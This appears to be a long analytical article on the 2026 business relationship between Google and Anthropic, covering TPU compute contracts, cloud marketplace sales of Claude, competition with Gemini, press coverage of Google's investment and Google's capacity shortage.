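Engineers write much of this software to suit a particular chip's memory and circuits. Nvidia's GPUs use a programming system called CUDA, and Amazon supplies its own tools for Trainium. TPUs rely on XLA, a compiler that translates a program into instructions for the chip. When a model moves to a new type of chip, engineers have to adapt its most heavily used routines, rewriting some completely, and then tune them for speed. A badly tuned model still works, but each answer takes longer and costs more.

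A large model runs on many chips at once. TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs have different amounts of memory and exchange data over different networks, so engineers moving a model from one type to another may need to divide it in a new way. They then have to test its answers, because the chips can round numbers slightly differently and small errors can build up over a long series of calculations. Moving a model partway through training is harder still. The engineers must also transfer the state of the training run and check that the model keeps learning as before.

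Anthropic has already done much of this work. It has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns jobs to TPUs, Trainium chips, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Forlini reports that the software took years of significant investment and helps Anthropic control costs. It also lets Anthropic move some jobs away from TPUs much more easily than a company that has used only one type of chip.

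Replacing several gigawatts of TPUs could be slow and expensive, since Anthropic would have to find other capacity and might have to adapt its software to different chips. It would also still owe Google the minimum payment for the TPUs it had stopped using.

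## Where Gemini and Claude compete, and where Google sells Claude

Anthropic's customers can switch from Claude to Gemini much more easily than Anthropic can stop using Google's chips, which would be slow and expensive. A company that has built software on one model can often connect it to another with modest changes, though it still has to test the results. Anthropic earns most of its money from such companies.

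### Models for developers

Both companies sell access to their models by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. Customers pay for the tokens their software sends to the model and those the model returns. About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by usage, Kahn reports. Alphabet counts Gemini sales within larger businesses such as Google Cloud, so the two companies' model revenue is hard to compare.

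Some of Anthropic's biggest customers probably sell Gemini too. Two customers, which Anthropic has not named, each provided 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both coding tools. The guess is unconfirmed but plausible, since both products rely on Claude and coding is one of its strengths. Both also offer models from Google and OpenAI. If the investors are right, Google could win some of this business whenever a programmer picks Gemini instead of Claude.

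Anthropic has since grown less dependent on any one buyer. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in 2026, and none provided more than 10%, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026).

But few customers have made long-term commitments, so Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. Its backlog, the contracted revenue it had not yet earned, was about $10.8 billion in June 2026, less than the $11.6 billion in revenue it earned in the second quarter.

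Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it might have to lower its token prices. It has some room to do so, because serving customers cost only $2.4 billion in the first half of the year. But it uses the rest of its revenue to train new models and pay for capacity it has already ordered. A long price war would therefore hurt Anthropic more than Google, which can fund Gemini from its other businesses.

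### Coding agents

A coding agent can read a company's software, change it, run tests and correct its own mistakes. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, publicly in mid-2025, and the product's run-rate revenue reached $1 billion within six months, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Google released a similar tool, Gemini CLI, in June 2025. By late 2026 the two companies' newest models included Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

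These agents use far more tokens than a chatbot because a single task can involve many rounds of reading, writing and testing code. Coding is therefore especially valuable to a company that charges by the token.

### Assistants for businesses and consumers

Anthropic sells Claude to businesses as an assistant for writing, research and analysis. Since January 2025, Google has included Gemini in business subscriptions to Workspace, its email and documents service. A company that uses Workspace may therefore already have Gemini when Anthropic tries to sell it Claude.

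In April 2026 Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to data from Ramp, a payment card and expense software company, reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp records what its clients pay for, so its data is more reliable than a survey of what managers remember buying. But those clients may not be typical of all businesses, and the number of customers doesn't show how much they spend. Payment data may also undercount Gemini, because a single payment to Google can cover email, documents and AI. The result is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's position against Google, though it is good evidence that Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI that spring.

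Anthropic's consumer business is smaller. Subscriptions brought in about $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, a fifth of the company's revenue. That figure probably overstates its consumer revenue, because some people buy individual plans for work.

Google has two large advantages with consumers. It can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine and Android phones, and it runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic has no advertising business. Anthropic therefore has to cover the cost of free users from what other customers pay. Claude can still hurt Google's advertising business indirectly when people ask it questions instead of searching Google.

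### Anthropic's slower growth after the spring

Google invested during Anthropic's fastest growth of the year. Anthropic's revenue rose 144%, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Growth then slowed sharply to 47% in the third quarter, when revenue reached $17.0 billion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled that quarter "relative to OpenAI and others" partly because users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also cites customers' concerns about how long Anthropic would keep their data when they used its Fable model, and adds that businesses may use less AI over the summer.

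A shortage of compute could have contributed too. Anthropic bought short-term capacity during the quarter, which suggests that it still had more demand than its long-term contracts could serve. That makes it less likely that customers were leaving in large numbers.

Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but it had probably slowed further by the end of October. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. At 47% growth a quarter, the run rate would have reached roughly $90 billion by the end of October, but it was about $81 billion. The comparison is rough because companies calculate run rates in different ways.

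The slowdown is weak evidence about Gemini, because Mowshowitz names OpenAI as the rival that did better, and Google is at most one of the "others". Google could even have gained more from Anthropic's growth than it lost, since it owned part of the company and sold some of Claude's output through its own cloud.

### One sale of Claude on Google Cloud

Suppose a retailer that keeps its data on Google Cloud wants an AI model to answer customers' emails. It compares the models on Vertex AI and chooses Claude over Gemini.

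1. Anthropic sets the price of Claude and has a contract with the retailer.
2. The retailer's software sends the emails to Claude through Google Cloud. Anthropic is responsible for providing the service.
3. Google bills the retailer and collects the money.
4. Google keeps a distribution fee and Anthropic receives the rest.

On a $100 bill, Google's fee would be about $16 at the average rate for 2025. Reuters calculated that rate from a draft of the prospectus, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on roughly $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google. Because the average covers both companies, Google's own rate could be higher or lower.

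Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI has told its investors and employees that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it is the "principal" in the sale because it sets the price and provides the service, and that accounting rules therefore require it to report the full amount.

The amount in dispute depends on the revenue figure used. If the cloud providers still kept 16% in 2026, their fees were about $1.3 billion in the first half, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue. At the $47 billion run rate Anthropic announced in May, 8% would be about $3.7 billion a year. OpenAI's complaint is a reasonable warning about comparing the two companies' revenue, but it does not change how much money Anthropic keeps.

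Anthropic also relies on Amazon and Google to collect payments from some of its customers and pass them on. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two companies were responsible for collecting 60% of that, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with either company could delay the payments it collects, even though Anthropic has its own contracts with the customers.

In return, Anthropic reaches businesses that can add Claude to their existing cloud accounts. It says in the prospectus that a company would find it hard to reach so many customers alone. Google earns a fee and gives the retailer a reason to stay on Google Cloud, although it would have kept the whole $100 if the retailer had chosen Gemini.

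### Google's part of marketplace revenue

Sales through cloud marketplaces like Vertex AI provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. McEachran gives the same percentage for January to September. The first half is more likely to be right, because Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus only in November, after McEachran's article came out.

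The table combines those percentages with the annual revenue Rijo reports. The 2025 marketplace revenue comes from the draft prospectus, and the other amounts in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share from marketplaces | Revenue from marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | About $124 million |
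| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | About $7.8 billion |

Anthropic became much more dependent on the marketplaces between 2023 and 2025. Marketplace sales in the first six months of 2026 were more than three times those for all of 2025, but their share of Anthropic's total sales barely changed because direct sales grew almost as fast.

These percentages combine Google with Amazon, and the 2026 figure may also include Microsoft, which also sells Claude. Amazon's share is probably the largest, since Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider, but that term refers to where Anthropic gets its computing services, not necessarily where customers buy Claude.

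If Google handled a third of marketplace sales in the first half of 2026, it sold about $2.6 billion of Claude and kept roughly $420 million at its 2025 fee rate. If it had handled every marketplace sale, its fees would have been about $1.3 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google for compute average more than $8 billion every six months over the life of their contract. Selling Claude is therefore a much smaller business for Google than supplying Anthropic with compute, although the compute payments may start below that average.

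### What the companies say about each other

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as both cloud providers and competitors. It says that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and make it harder to get compute. It also warns that the cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, and could use this information when deciding how much capacity to give Anthropic or how hard to promote Claude.

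The retailer's purchase illustrates the warning about prices. Google bills the retailer, so it can see what the retailer pays for Claude, and it also sets the price of Gemini. Anthropic can't see Google's sales in the same way. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers considered the risk important enough to tell investors about. It is not evidence that Google has misused the pricing information, because companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

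According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The plan requires a great deal of compute, much of which Anthropic will get from Google, one of those rivals.

Alphabet has said much less, and its 2026 filings apparently do not name Anthropic. Alphabet may not have to, because it is so large that the compute contract matters far less to its shareholders than to Anthropic's.

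Zinner reports that Google also buys Anthropic's models for its own use or for its products, as do Amazon and Microsoft. No single customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, so Google's own purchases were at most about $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026 and may have been far smaller. These purchases mean that Google pays for Claude in at least some cases where it could have used Gemini.

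## How the press and analysts described the relationship

Reporters covering the April investment knew the sum, the valuation and a figure of 5 gigawatts. They did not know that Anthropic had agreed to pay Google well over $100 billion for computing capacity, which Anthropic's prospectus later revealed, so they largely had to infer why Google would fund a competitor.

### The first reports

Bloomberg broke the story on Friday 24 April. The opening sentence of the Bloomberg Law version gave the sum and called the companies "at once partners and rivals". Reuters followed the same day, describing Anthropic as a startup "which is also [Google's] rival in the global AI race". The rest of the Reuters report was mostly about Anthropic's fast growth and its search for capacity, and did not mention Gemini.

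The News International published a fuller account two days later, with much of the same wording and the subheading "Hunt for computing power". Reuters had listed both Broadcom and Google in Anthropic's recent capacity agreement, but the later article named only Broadcom, so its readers would not have learned that Google was selling capacity to the company it was funding.

Axios focused more on the pattern across the industry, writing that "Tech companies with their own AI ambitions keep betting on Anthropic" and that "The AI financing circle keeps circling". It reported that Anthropic would spend $100 billion with Amazon but gave no such figure for Google, so the circular financing was clearer in Amazon's deal.

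Technology publications disagreed about what the investment meant. Schoon, in *Google investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, the company behind Claude*, wrote that Google was investing "despite its own Gemini model competing", and cited another Bloomberg report from that week about Google's concern over its position in AI coding. The Next Web's *Google is investing up to $40 billion in a company* went much further, describing Anthropic in its headline as a company "that is beating Gemini" and calling the investment "an admission that Gemini alone is not enough".

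Other reports hardly treated the deal as a story about rivals. *Anthropic Draws Google's $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal* (Ticong, 2026) said that the cheque "comes with compute attached" and did not mention that the companies compete. *Google betting $40B on Anthropic in AI Race!* (Vogel, 2026) quoted BankInfoSecurity's headline, which also referred to the "AI Compute Race". Neowin's headline, *Google is investing $10 billion in hot AI startup Anthropic*, was more careful than most because it used the sum Google had firmly committed instead of the $40 billion maximum.

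SiliconANGLE's *The Google-Anthropic partnership made trust the strategy behind a $30B run rate* (2026) gave the warmest description, calling the relationship "one of the most consequential partnerships in enterprise AI". The article featured a joint interview with Jim Anderson of Google Cloud and Dan Rosenthal of Anthropic, who both manage partnerships for their employers and so had little reason to dwell on the competition.

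The table shows what readers of six of these reports would have learned about Google's different roles.

| Report | Presents Google as a competitor | Gives the size of Google's existing stake | Presents Google as a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Yes | No | Yes |
| The News International | Yes | No | No |
| Axios | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schoon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ticong | No | No | Yes |
| The Next Web | Yes | Yes, about 14% | Yes |

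The existing stake was an important omission, because a large shareholder buying more shares is less surprising than a company suddenly funding its rival.

The reports also disagreed about how much capacity was new. Unlike CNBC, The Next Web added the 5 gigawatts to the 3.5 announced earlier in April. Ticong wrote that Google would provide the 5 gigawatts over five years and that several more gigawatts could follow.

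### What Google and Anthropic said

The public terms of the investment came from Anthropic. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment on the Friday, but Anthropic confirmed the amounts and valuation later that day.

Anthropic said it made its agreements with Google to meet demand for Claude. On 6 April, it had said that the new TPU capacity would help it "serve extraordinary demand from customers worldwide". This reason does not explain why Google wanted more of Anthropic's shares.

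Thomas Kurian gave the fullest explanation of the relationship from Google's side in Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter, asked whether Google still benefited if Anthropic won deals at Gemini's expense. Kurian replied that Google makes money from many parts of its technology and that "we don't see it as a zero sum".

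Kurian gave several reasons for selling TPUs to other AI developers. The income helps pay for Google's own research. Outside customers can use chips that would otherwise sit idle at night, when fewer people use Google's search engine and the Gemini app. Larger orders get Google better terms from its suppliers, which lowers the cost of the chips it keeps.

Kurian was more guarded about TPUs in other companies' data centres. "I would not assume everything you read in the press is true," he told Thompson, before confirming that Google offers the same machines there as in its own cloud.

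The interview took place on 15 April, before the investment became public, so Thompson asked only about Anthropic as a customer. Kurian's answer is therefore good evidence of why Google sells chips to a rival, but it doesn't directly explain why Google also buys the rival's shares.

Alphabet's executives could have explained the investment on 29 April, when they discussed quarterly results with Wall Street analysts. But nobody names Anthropic in the transcript, Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Seven of the nine analysts who asked questions did raise Google's computing capacity, its chips or the profitability of its cloud business.

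Justin Post of Bank of America came closest to asking about Anthropic. Post had to ask twice how profitable Google's "$100 billion deals" with generative AI companies would be. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, said there was "nothing to comment on any specific contracts", but that Google considers the return on its capital when deciding who gets scarce capacity.

Asked how Google divides its capacity, Pichai said it starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train leading models, then plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud. Google Cloud would have earned more that quarter if it could have met demand. By his account, Google provides for Gemini's training before it serves customers such as Anthropic.

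Alphabet said equally little about its shareholding. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, attributed most of the quarter's $37.7 billion in other income to gains on shares in private companies, without naming any. *Google and Amazon's biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) identified Anthropic as the main source. Alphabet did not immediately respond to Roytburg's questions. Amazon, which had a similar gain, told Roytburg that its investment in Anthropic was separate from the two companies' commercial relationship.

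### Four explanations

The coverage and comments from that week contain four explanations of Google's investment.

One view is that Google sells Anthropic more chips and cloud services as Anthropic grows, so it can profit even when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini.

Kurian gave this explanation, though as head of Google Cloud he had reason to prefer it. Some analysts' questions also fit it. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked how Google prices the TPUs it sells to other companies, given that it could earn high returns by keeping them in its own cloud. Michael Nathanson of the research firm MoffettNathanson asked how Google chooses between its own projects and outside customers when it is short of capacity. Their questions show what investors wanted to know, but neither analyst offered a view on Google's motive.

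Morgan Stanley later had a financial interest in the same building programme. MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) reports that by the end of July it was leading a group of banks that planned to lend $15 billion to Nexus Data Centers, a Texas developer. Anthropic was to lease the data centres, with guarantees from Google.

Google may instead be hedging. If Claude keeps taking business from Gemini, Google's shares in Anthropic should gain value and offset part of the loss.

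The Next Web wrote that Google is "hedging against Gemini's inadequacy". This was the publication's own interpretation, and no one at Google had given it as a reason. Axios similarly predicted that compute suppliers would "keep betting on different labs". None of the analysts on Alphabet's call asked whether Gemini was falling behind.

A more sceptical explanation is that the money travels in a circle. Google invests in Anthropic, which spends heavily on Google's chips and cloud services. Together these can raise both Google's sales and the reported value of its stake.

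Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant who has taught at Columbia Business School, told Roytburg that the accounting for the stake was uncontroversial, because companies must update the value of private shares when a new funding round sets a price. Roytburg mentions no financial interest of his in either company. But Willens found it interesting that Google and Amazon, which take part in those rounds, could "control or influence the value of one of their own assets". This concern is narrower than one about money moving in a full circle, because it applies even if Anthropic never spends any of the money with Google.

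The last explanation is that Google is gaining influence over a rival. The more Anthropic depends on Google's money and chips, the harder it would be for Anthropic to act against Google's interests, even though Google's shares carry no voting rights.

The Next Web wrote that Google wants to make it "prohibitively expensive" for Anthropic to leave TPUs. It cited no source for this intention, and customers can become dependent on a supplier without the supplier planning it. It also noted that US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden had written to ask about the companies' relationship because they were concerned about competition.

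These explanations can all be true at once. The Next Web's article used three of them, since it also called the investment "a cloud computing play disguised as an AI investment".

### How the coverage changed after April

In June, reporters began to describe Google as a guarantor as well as an investor. On 10 June the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, that Google's lease guarantees were supporting about $35 billion of financing for Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites. The article presented Google as an important source of credit for the whole arrangement and called Google, Broadcom and Anthropic an "iron triangle". It also described a wider network of deals among technology companies, including Google's agreement to rent capacity from SpaceX for about $920 million a month.

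Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* summarised a report in *The Information* that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, for over 1 gigawatt of capacity, and had discussed getting Google's financial support for them.

The circular explanation became prominent in the coverage after Alphabet reported its results on 22 July. The company's quarterly profit was $112.1 billion, helped by $99 billion of pre-tax gains on its shareholdings, mainly in Anthropic and SpaceX. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*, wrote that "the same dollars go in a loop". In April, Roytburg had focused on how investors could raise the value of their own stakes. The July article added Anthropic's payments to Google Cloud, whose revenue had grown 82% in a year.

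In April, the worry behind the hedging explanation appeared mostly in the technology press, but by July analysts were raising it with Google directly. On the July call they asked whether Google had "quietly ceded the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic", in the words of The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. Pichai insisted, "We've had clearly frontier models", but conceded that Google needed to catch up in coding. Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* reports that analysts pressed him repeatedly, partly because Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro.

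A few days later, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google's lease guarantees covered up to $44 billion, compared with $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025. In June the guarantees had looked mainly like help for Anthropic, but Dina described them as a way for Google to sell its chips in competition with Nvidia.

The October prospectus shifted attention from what Google might pay Anthropic, the main figure in April, to what Anthropic had to pay Google and its other suppliers. Kahn's headline said Anthropic was "on the hook for billions in compute", and Sean's said the company's filing "locks in $276B for three clouds".

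On 10 November 2026, EconoTimes wrote that the filing made Google part of Anthropic's "funding and computing disclosures". The same day, a brief item in the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经, *谷歌、英伟达等七家公司承诺向Anthropic投资260亿美元* (2026), reported the $26 billion placement without mentioning that Google and Anthropic were rivals.

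## The view that Google gains by selling capacity to a rival

Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud told Stratechery that most of the large AI labs use some of Google's technology, so Google can profit when any of them grows. Anthropic is a very large customer for computing capacity, which is in short supply. If Google turned Anthropic away, it would lose a lot of money, and Claude would still be on the market.

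### Why Google sells chips to competitors

In *Google Cloud CEO*, a YouTube interview, Berman (2026) asked Kurian why Google didn't hoard its chips. Renting them to competitors looks foolish if the first company to build AI as capable as people wins the whole market. Kurian replied, "You have to make money to fund all of this."

Google earns money on both the model and the chip when a customer uses Gemini, because it owns both, but only on the chip when Claude runs on a TPU. Kurian said the margins are "great" either way, since Google designs the chip itself. A cloud company that rents out Nvidia's GPUs must buy them at a price that includes Nvidia's profit. Google rents out GPUs too, but it doesn't have to rely on them.

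Outside customers also help pay for the design of each new TPU generation, and that design costs the same however many chips Google makes. Suppose it costs $3 billion. The design would then add $3,000 to the cost of each chip if Google made one million, but $1,000 if it made three million. Anthropic's first large TPU agreement covered up to a million chips, enough to reduce the design cost per chip significantly. The saving applies to every TPU, including those that run Gemini.

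Anthropic's orders also help Google compete with Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has claimed that Nvidia's systems produce tokens more cheaply than any others once all costs are counted. When Berman raised this claim with Kurian, Kurian answered that other labs would not be asking for TPUs if they were much more expensive. Anthropic's orders are better evidence for other buyers than Google's own use of TPUs for Gemini, because Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs and can compare their costs directly.

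Still, a lab that is short of compute will take almost any chip that works. Anthropic has ordered gigawatts of TPUs, but it also agreed to rent Nvidia GPUs from SpaceXAI at great expense. Its TPU orders are good evidence that the chips can train and run a leading model, but weaker evidence that they are the cheapest way to do it.

Google wants to sell TPUs well beyond the AI labs. Kurian named the trading firm Citadel Securities and the US Department of Energy as users. The eighth generation of TPUs comes in two versions, the 8t for training models and the 8i for running them. Google connects 9,600 of the 8t chips in a single system and says it performs three times as well as the previous generation.

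The last argument for this view is that Anthropic could have bought the capacity elsewhere. It has large contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and any of them could have competed for the order it placed with Google. If one of them had won it, Google would still have had Anthropic as a rival, but without the income from the order.

This argument is stronger for the 2030s than for 2026 and 2027. *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, by 龙, reports that Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that cloud compute is sold out until 2028. The remark is second-hand, but Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter also suggests that spare capacity was expensive. By refusing Anthropic, Google might have held Claude back for a year or two while it tried to catch up in coding with Gemini.

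Kurian's reasons would apply equally to a customer in which Google owned no shares, so the profits from selling compute do not by themselves explain why Google bought shares in Anthropic. The investment may have helped Google win Anthropic's order, since Amazon was also offering Anthropic both cash and capacity, but neither Google nor Anthropic has said so.

### What Google Cloud earns

Google Cloud's results fit the first part of Kurian's case. In the third quarter of 2025, it had revenue of $15.2 billion and operating income of $3.6 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. A year later, revenue had doubled to $30.7 billion and operating income had tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

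Google Cloud's revenue growth sped up through 2026, from 63% in the first quarter to 82% in the second and 103% in the third, each compared with the same quarter of 2025. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from about 24% to 36.2% in a year. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that some investors had thought the margin peaked in the second quarter. Over the year, nearly half of each extra dollar of revenue became operating profit.

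These figures cover everything Google Cloud sells, including Workspace, data tools and security products. In the July *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) also credited Gemini with driving growth. Google Cloud became much more profitable while it was selling capacity to AI labs, but the results don't show how much of the profit came from Anthropic.

Anthropic's minimum payments total $121.3 billion over the whole contract, an average of roughly $16.5 billion a year. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $123 billion a year. At that pace, Anthropic's average annual minimum is about 13% of Google Cloud's yearly revenue, and the contract's total minimum is close to one full year of it.

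At its average cloud margin, Google would make an operating profit of about $6 billion a year on those payments, or $44 billion over the contract. A customer as large as Anthropic may well have negotiated a lower price, which would reduce the profit. But Anthropic could spend more than its minimum. Pichai said in July that existing cloud customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%. If Anthropic did the same, it would pay Google about $25 billion a year.

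Google Cloud's backlog grew even faster than its revenue. It was $155 billion in September 2025 and more than $460 billion in March 2026, nearly double the figure three months earlier, Capital Brief reported. By the end of June it was $514 billion.

Alphabet hasn't disclosed how much of the backlog comes from Anthropic, but the prospectus allows a rough estimate. The minimums in the October and November filings equal 22% to 24% of the June backlog. The estimate is slightly too high if Google had already earned some of the money by then, and too low if the backlog includes other Anthropic purchases. Sean calculates a similar share for Amazon, where Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of the cloud backlog.

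The timing also suggests that Anthropic was important to the backlog's growth. The two companies signed their hosting agreement in March, during the quarter when the backlog rose by more than $200 billion. If the original minimum was close to the later figures, Anthropic accounted for about half of that increase.

If the $200 billion in the earlier press report was all under firm contract by June, Anthropic's share would have been about 39%.

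### Who gets the scarce chips

The main objection to Kurian's case is that Google doesn't have enough capacity for everyone. If Google had spare chips, the only harm to Gemini from renting them to Anthropic would be losing some customers. In a shortage, the chips it rents to Anthropic could instead train Gemini or serve Google's other customers.

Sundar Pichai has continued to acknowledge the shortage since the April earnings call. In July, he said that demand for Google's models was strong and that "we continue to be supply constrained". In October, he told the *Big Technology Podcast* that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to secure capacity for 2027.

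In the same interview, Pichai confirmed that Google DeepMind still has priority for compute. Google Cloud's plans take account of forecasts, signs of demand and existing commitments. He described the result as "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), but did not estimate the amount.

If Pichai's account is right, the shortage mostly affects Google Cloud's customers and has little effect on Gemini's training. But Google also needs capacity to run Gemini for paying customers, and Pichai was talking about demand for Google's models when he said in July that supply was limited. A chip that runs Claude for Anthropic could instead have run Gemini for one of those customers, and Google would have earned money on the model as well as the chip.

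Whether that would have been more profitable depends on what Anthropic pays. Kurian declined to compare the profit on a TPU running Gemini with the profit on one rented to a lab. Anthropic's fixed minimum payments are more dependable than Gemini's sales.

In the Stratechery interview, Kurian called the idea that Google has to take capacity from one customer to supply another "an overly simplistic view". TPUs in other companies' data centres, for example, can add to the total supply because they don't need Google's buildings or electricity.

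This answers only part of the objection, because the supply of chips is also limited. Kurian said in the same interview that TPUs for outside data centres come from the same "global allocation" as Google's own. Pichai, in remarks reported by PPC Land, named memory chips as a bottleneck and called the number of silicon wafers entering production a more "fundamental" constraint. He thought power and permits were easier problems to solve, and those are the problems that outside data centres help with most. A TPU in one of Anthropic's Fluidstack buildings still uses memory and silicon that Google could have put in a TPU for Gemini.

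Google's long planning time makes it harder to blame the 2026 shortage on any one contract. Pichai said the capacity available in 2026 reflected choices he made in 2024, before Anthropic's largest TPU orders. The capacity ordered in April 2026 will not start to arrive until 2027, so the smaller October 2025 order is more likely to have contributed to the shortage.

Google has also been renting compute from others. Pichai said the company had leased short-term capacity over the previous year to help some of its customers. He did not name the supplier, but Google's reported deal with SpaceX, at $920 million a month, would cost about $11 billion a year, two-thirds of the average annual minimum that Anthropic will pay Google.

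Google is therefore buying capacity from one company while it sells capacity to another. This can still make sense, because the SpaceX capacity may fill a short gap while Google finishes its own data centres, and some customers may prefer SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs to TPUs. But the purchase is strong evidence that Google's own data centres can't meet all the demand, and it weakens the idea that Anthropic is mainly using chips that would otherwise sit idle.

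There is little public evidence of a dispute inside Google. Stratechery's Ben Thompson asked Kurian about his meetings with Google DeepMind and the consumer businesses, and Kurian described regular discussions in which executives balance their priorities. Berman asked whether the Gemini team ever complains that it doesn't have enough compute. Kurian did not deny it, and replied that demand would exceed supply for the next ten years. An executive is unlikely to describe a serious quarrel in a promotional interview, so his answers are weak evidence that there was none.

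Pichai rejects the most extreme version of the argument for selling capacity. According to 龙, some investment bank reports had suggested that small, cheap models were good enough for most businesses, so Google could leave the most advanced models to others and rent out its TPUs at high prices, much as Nvidia profits from selling chips to every lab. Pichai answered that companies with leading models see new abilities earlier and can use those models to build better ones. He called using enough compute to stay at the frontier non-negotiable, although he thought some scarcity could push researchers to find more efficient methods.

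### Paying for more capacity

Alphabet is trying to end the shortage by building more capacity. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Pichai said that Alphabet's annual capital spending had grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion. In July, the company raised its forecast for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to a headline carried by 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发* (2026). Gerut reports that it expects to spend about $300 billion in 2027.

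The spending has used up the cash that Google's businesses generate. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after paying running costs and capital spending, was negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter, its first negative figure in decades, and negative $9.1 billion in the third. Capital spending in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

Alphabet raised some of the money by selling about $85 billion of stock in June, a sale that Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, called the largest equity offering in history. After the third-quarter results, its shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading, partly because Google Search had grown more slowly than analysts expected. The independent analyst Luke Lango told clients investors were punishing Alphabet for using shareholders' money to pay for AI infrastructure.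 Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said Alphabet would give more detail on capital spending in the fourth quarter.

Anthropic's minimum payments average $16.5 billion a year, which helps, as Kurian says, but equals only about 8% of Alphabet's capital spending in 2026. For capacity in its own data centres, Google also has to spend most of the money before Anthropic pays to use it. The contract could therefore add to the strain on Alphabet's cash in its early years, even if it is very profitable by 2033.

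Google Cloud's high margin does not fully show this strain. Kurian said that the cloud business takes about half of Alphabet's capital, which would have been roughly $26 billion in the third quarter, more than twice Google Cloud's operating income. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use, so much of the recent spending has yet to reduce Google Cloud's reported profit.

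Selling TPUs for use in other companies' data centres puts less pressure on Alphabet's cash, because outside lenders finance the chips and buildings. Kurian told Stratechery that this kind of sale produces cash "in a different way than putting CapEx" (capital expenditure). Google still takes on some risk through its lease guarantees.

### Whether supplying Anthropic has slowed Gemini

The best reason to suspect a slowdown is that Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro. The model was still in testing in late July, when Google was short of compute and some of its TPUs were running Claude.

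But Pichai did not suggest on the July call that Anthropic had caused the delay. He said Google had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. If the teams working on Gemini 3.5 Pro were short of chips, Gemini 4 may have been a bigger reason than Anthropic. The delay could also have had nothing to do with compute, since a company may hold back a model if its quality is disappointing.

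Google released Gemini 4 Argon about two months later. Customers used it to process 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, three times as many as Gemini 3.0 over the same period, 龙 reports. Google had also found more capacity for its earlier models, whose APIs processed about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

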